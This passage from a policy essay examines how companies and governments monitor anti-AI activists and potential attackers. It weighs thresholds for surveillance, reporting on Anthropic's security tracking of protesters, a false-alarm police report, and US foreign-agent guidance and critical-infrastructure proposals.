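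The Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online discussions opposing the centres. Lubrano himself gives a reason to monitor such discussions. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, he says it is inaccurate to call these attackers lone wolves because they are embedded in "some sort of digital ecosystem".

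Studies of lone attackers strengthen the case, since they find that most attackers told somebody what they believed or intended. A warning also needs someone to receive it. When members of Stop AI worried about Sam Kirchner, they alerted the companies' security staff, who could tell employees to stay indoors. A company without such staff could have done very little.

Lubrano objects to the American strategy because it treats the problem as one of the far left. In European figures, left-wing and anarchist attacks did make up 36% of all terrorist attacks in 2025, including foiled and failed ones, but most hit property and they seldom caused casualties. Opponents of technology also include eco-fascists and people with no ideology at all, whom an investigator looking for anarchists would miss. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also warns that counterterrorism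 categories may be a poor fit for attackers who share no single ideology.

HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* proposes that monitoring start when opposition to a policy becomes hostility towards particular people or companies blamed for harm. That threshold is too broad for movements like these, because it would include a campaigner who says that a named executive is endangering the world and pickets his office. Threats, lists of home addresses and talk of weapons are much rarer among peaceful members, so monitoring for them would produce fewer false alarms.

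### Anthropic and the activists

In 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He described part of it as "pre-crime", a term from a science fiction story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The company did not respond to his request for comment, but his account can be partly checked against its own documents and earlier statements.

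Anthropic's job advertisements confirm that it watches activism. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists activism among the global threats to track, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states, and says that a separate team assesses individuals and groups "who may pose a risk to our people". In another advertisement, Anthropic sought a specialist to monitor social media and the dark web and to investigate "persons of interest".

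These documents don't show that the company keeps files on people merely for criticising it. Boguslaw's clearest example is of security staff learning that a protest would start early and taking an executive to a hotel's service entrance by another route. That requires knowing when a crowd will gather, but not necessarily investigating anyone in it. However, Anthropic has not said publicly how it distinguishes a protester from a person of interest, and lawful critics have reason to ask because activism appears in the same list as terrorism.

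Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that its tracking allows it to catch "escalation patterns early". The newspaper reported that the company's security staff had already been following several people involved in incidents reported to the police. The company has not said how many people it follows in total. Having followed those several people would suggest good judgement if the total were 20, but not if it were 20,000, which would suggest that the company was watching almost everyone who complained.

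One of Anthropic's reports to the police shows how a false alarm can happen. A man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The company reported him but, citing its own policy, refused to show officers the messages. He later said he had been joking, and police neither arrested nor charged him, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The law professor Eric Goldman had some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it said nothing and somebody died. He also thought such pressure leads companies to report people they know the police shouldn't be targeting. Withholding the messages protected the man's privacy in one sense, but it also kept the police from judging for themselves whether he was serious.

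### What the US government has said

As of early December 2026, the US government appears to have published no guidance specifically on anti-technology violence. The closest is a September warning from the Justice Department about foreign influence. It said people who further a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, reads it as aimed at opponents of AI, because President Trump had begun blaming China for that opposition two days earlier. This reading is an inference, since the warning names no particular protests. The warning would still worry an organiser unsure whether a lawful march against a data centre might count.

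A proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, could matter more. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Research* that AI companies and the government lack the shared information and protection standards that other vital industries have. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that unnamed sources expect the designation to be used largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. Companies and police could use the same information-sharing channel to pass on a specific threat against an engineer or a list of people who attended a rally, so much depends on what the rules allow them to exchange.
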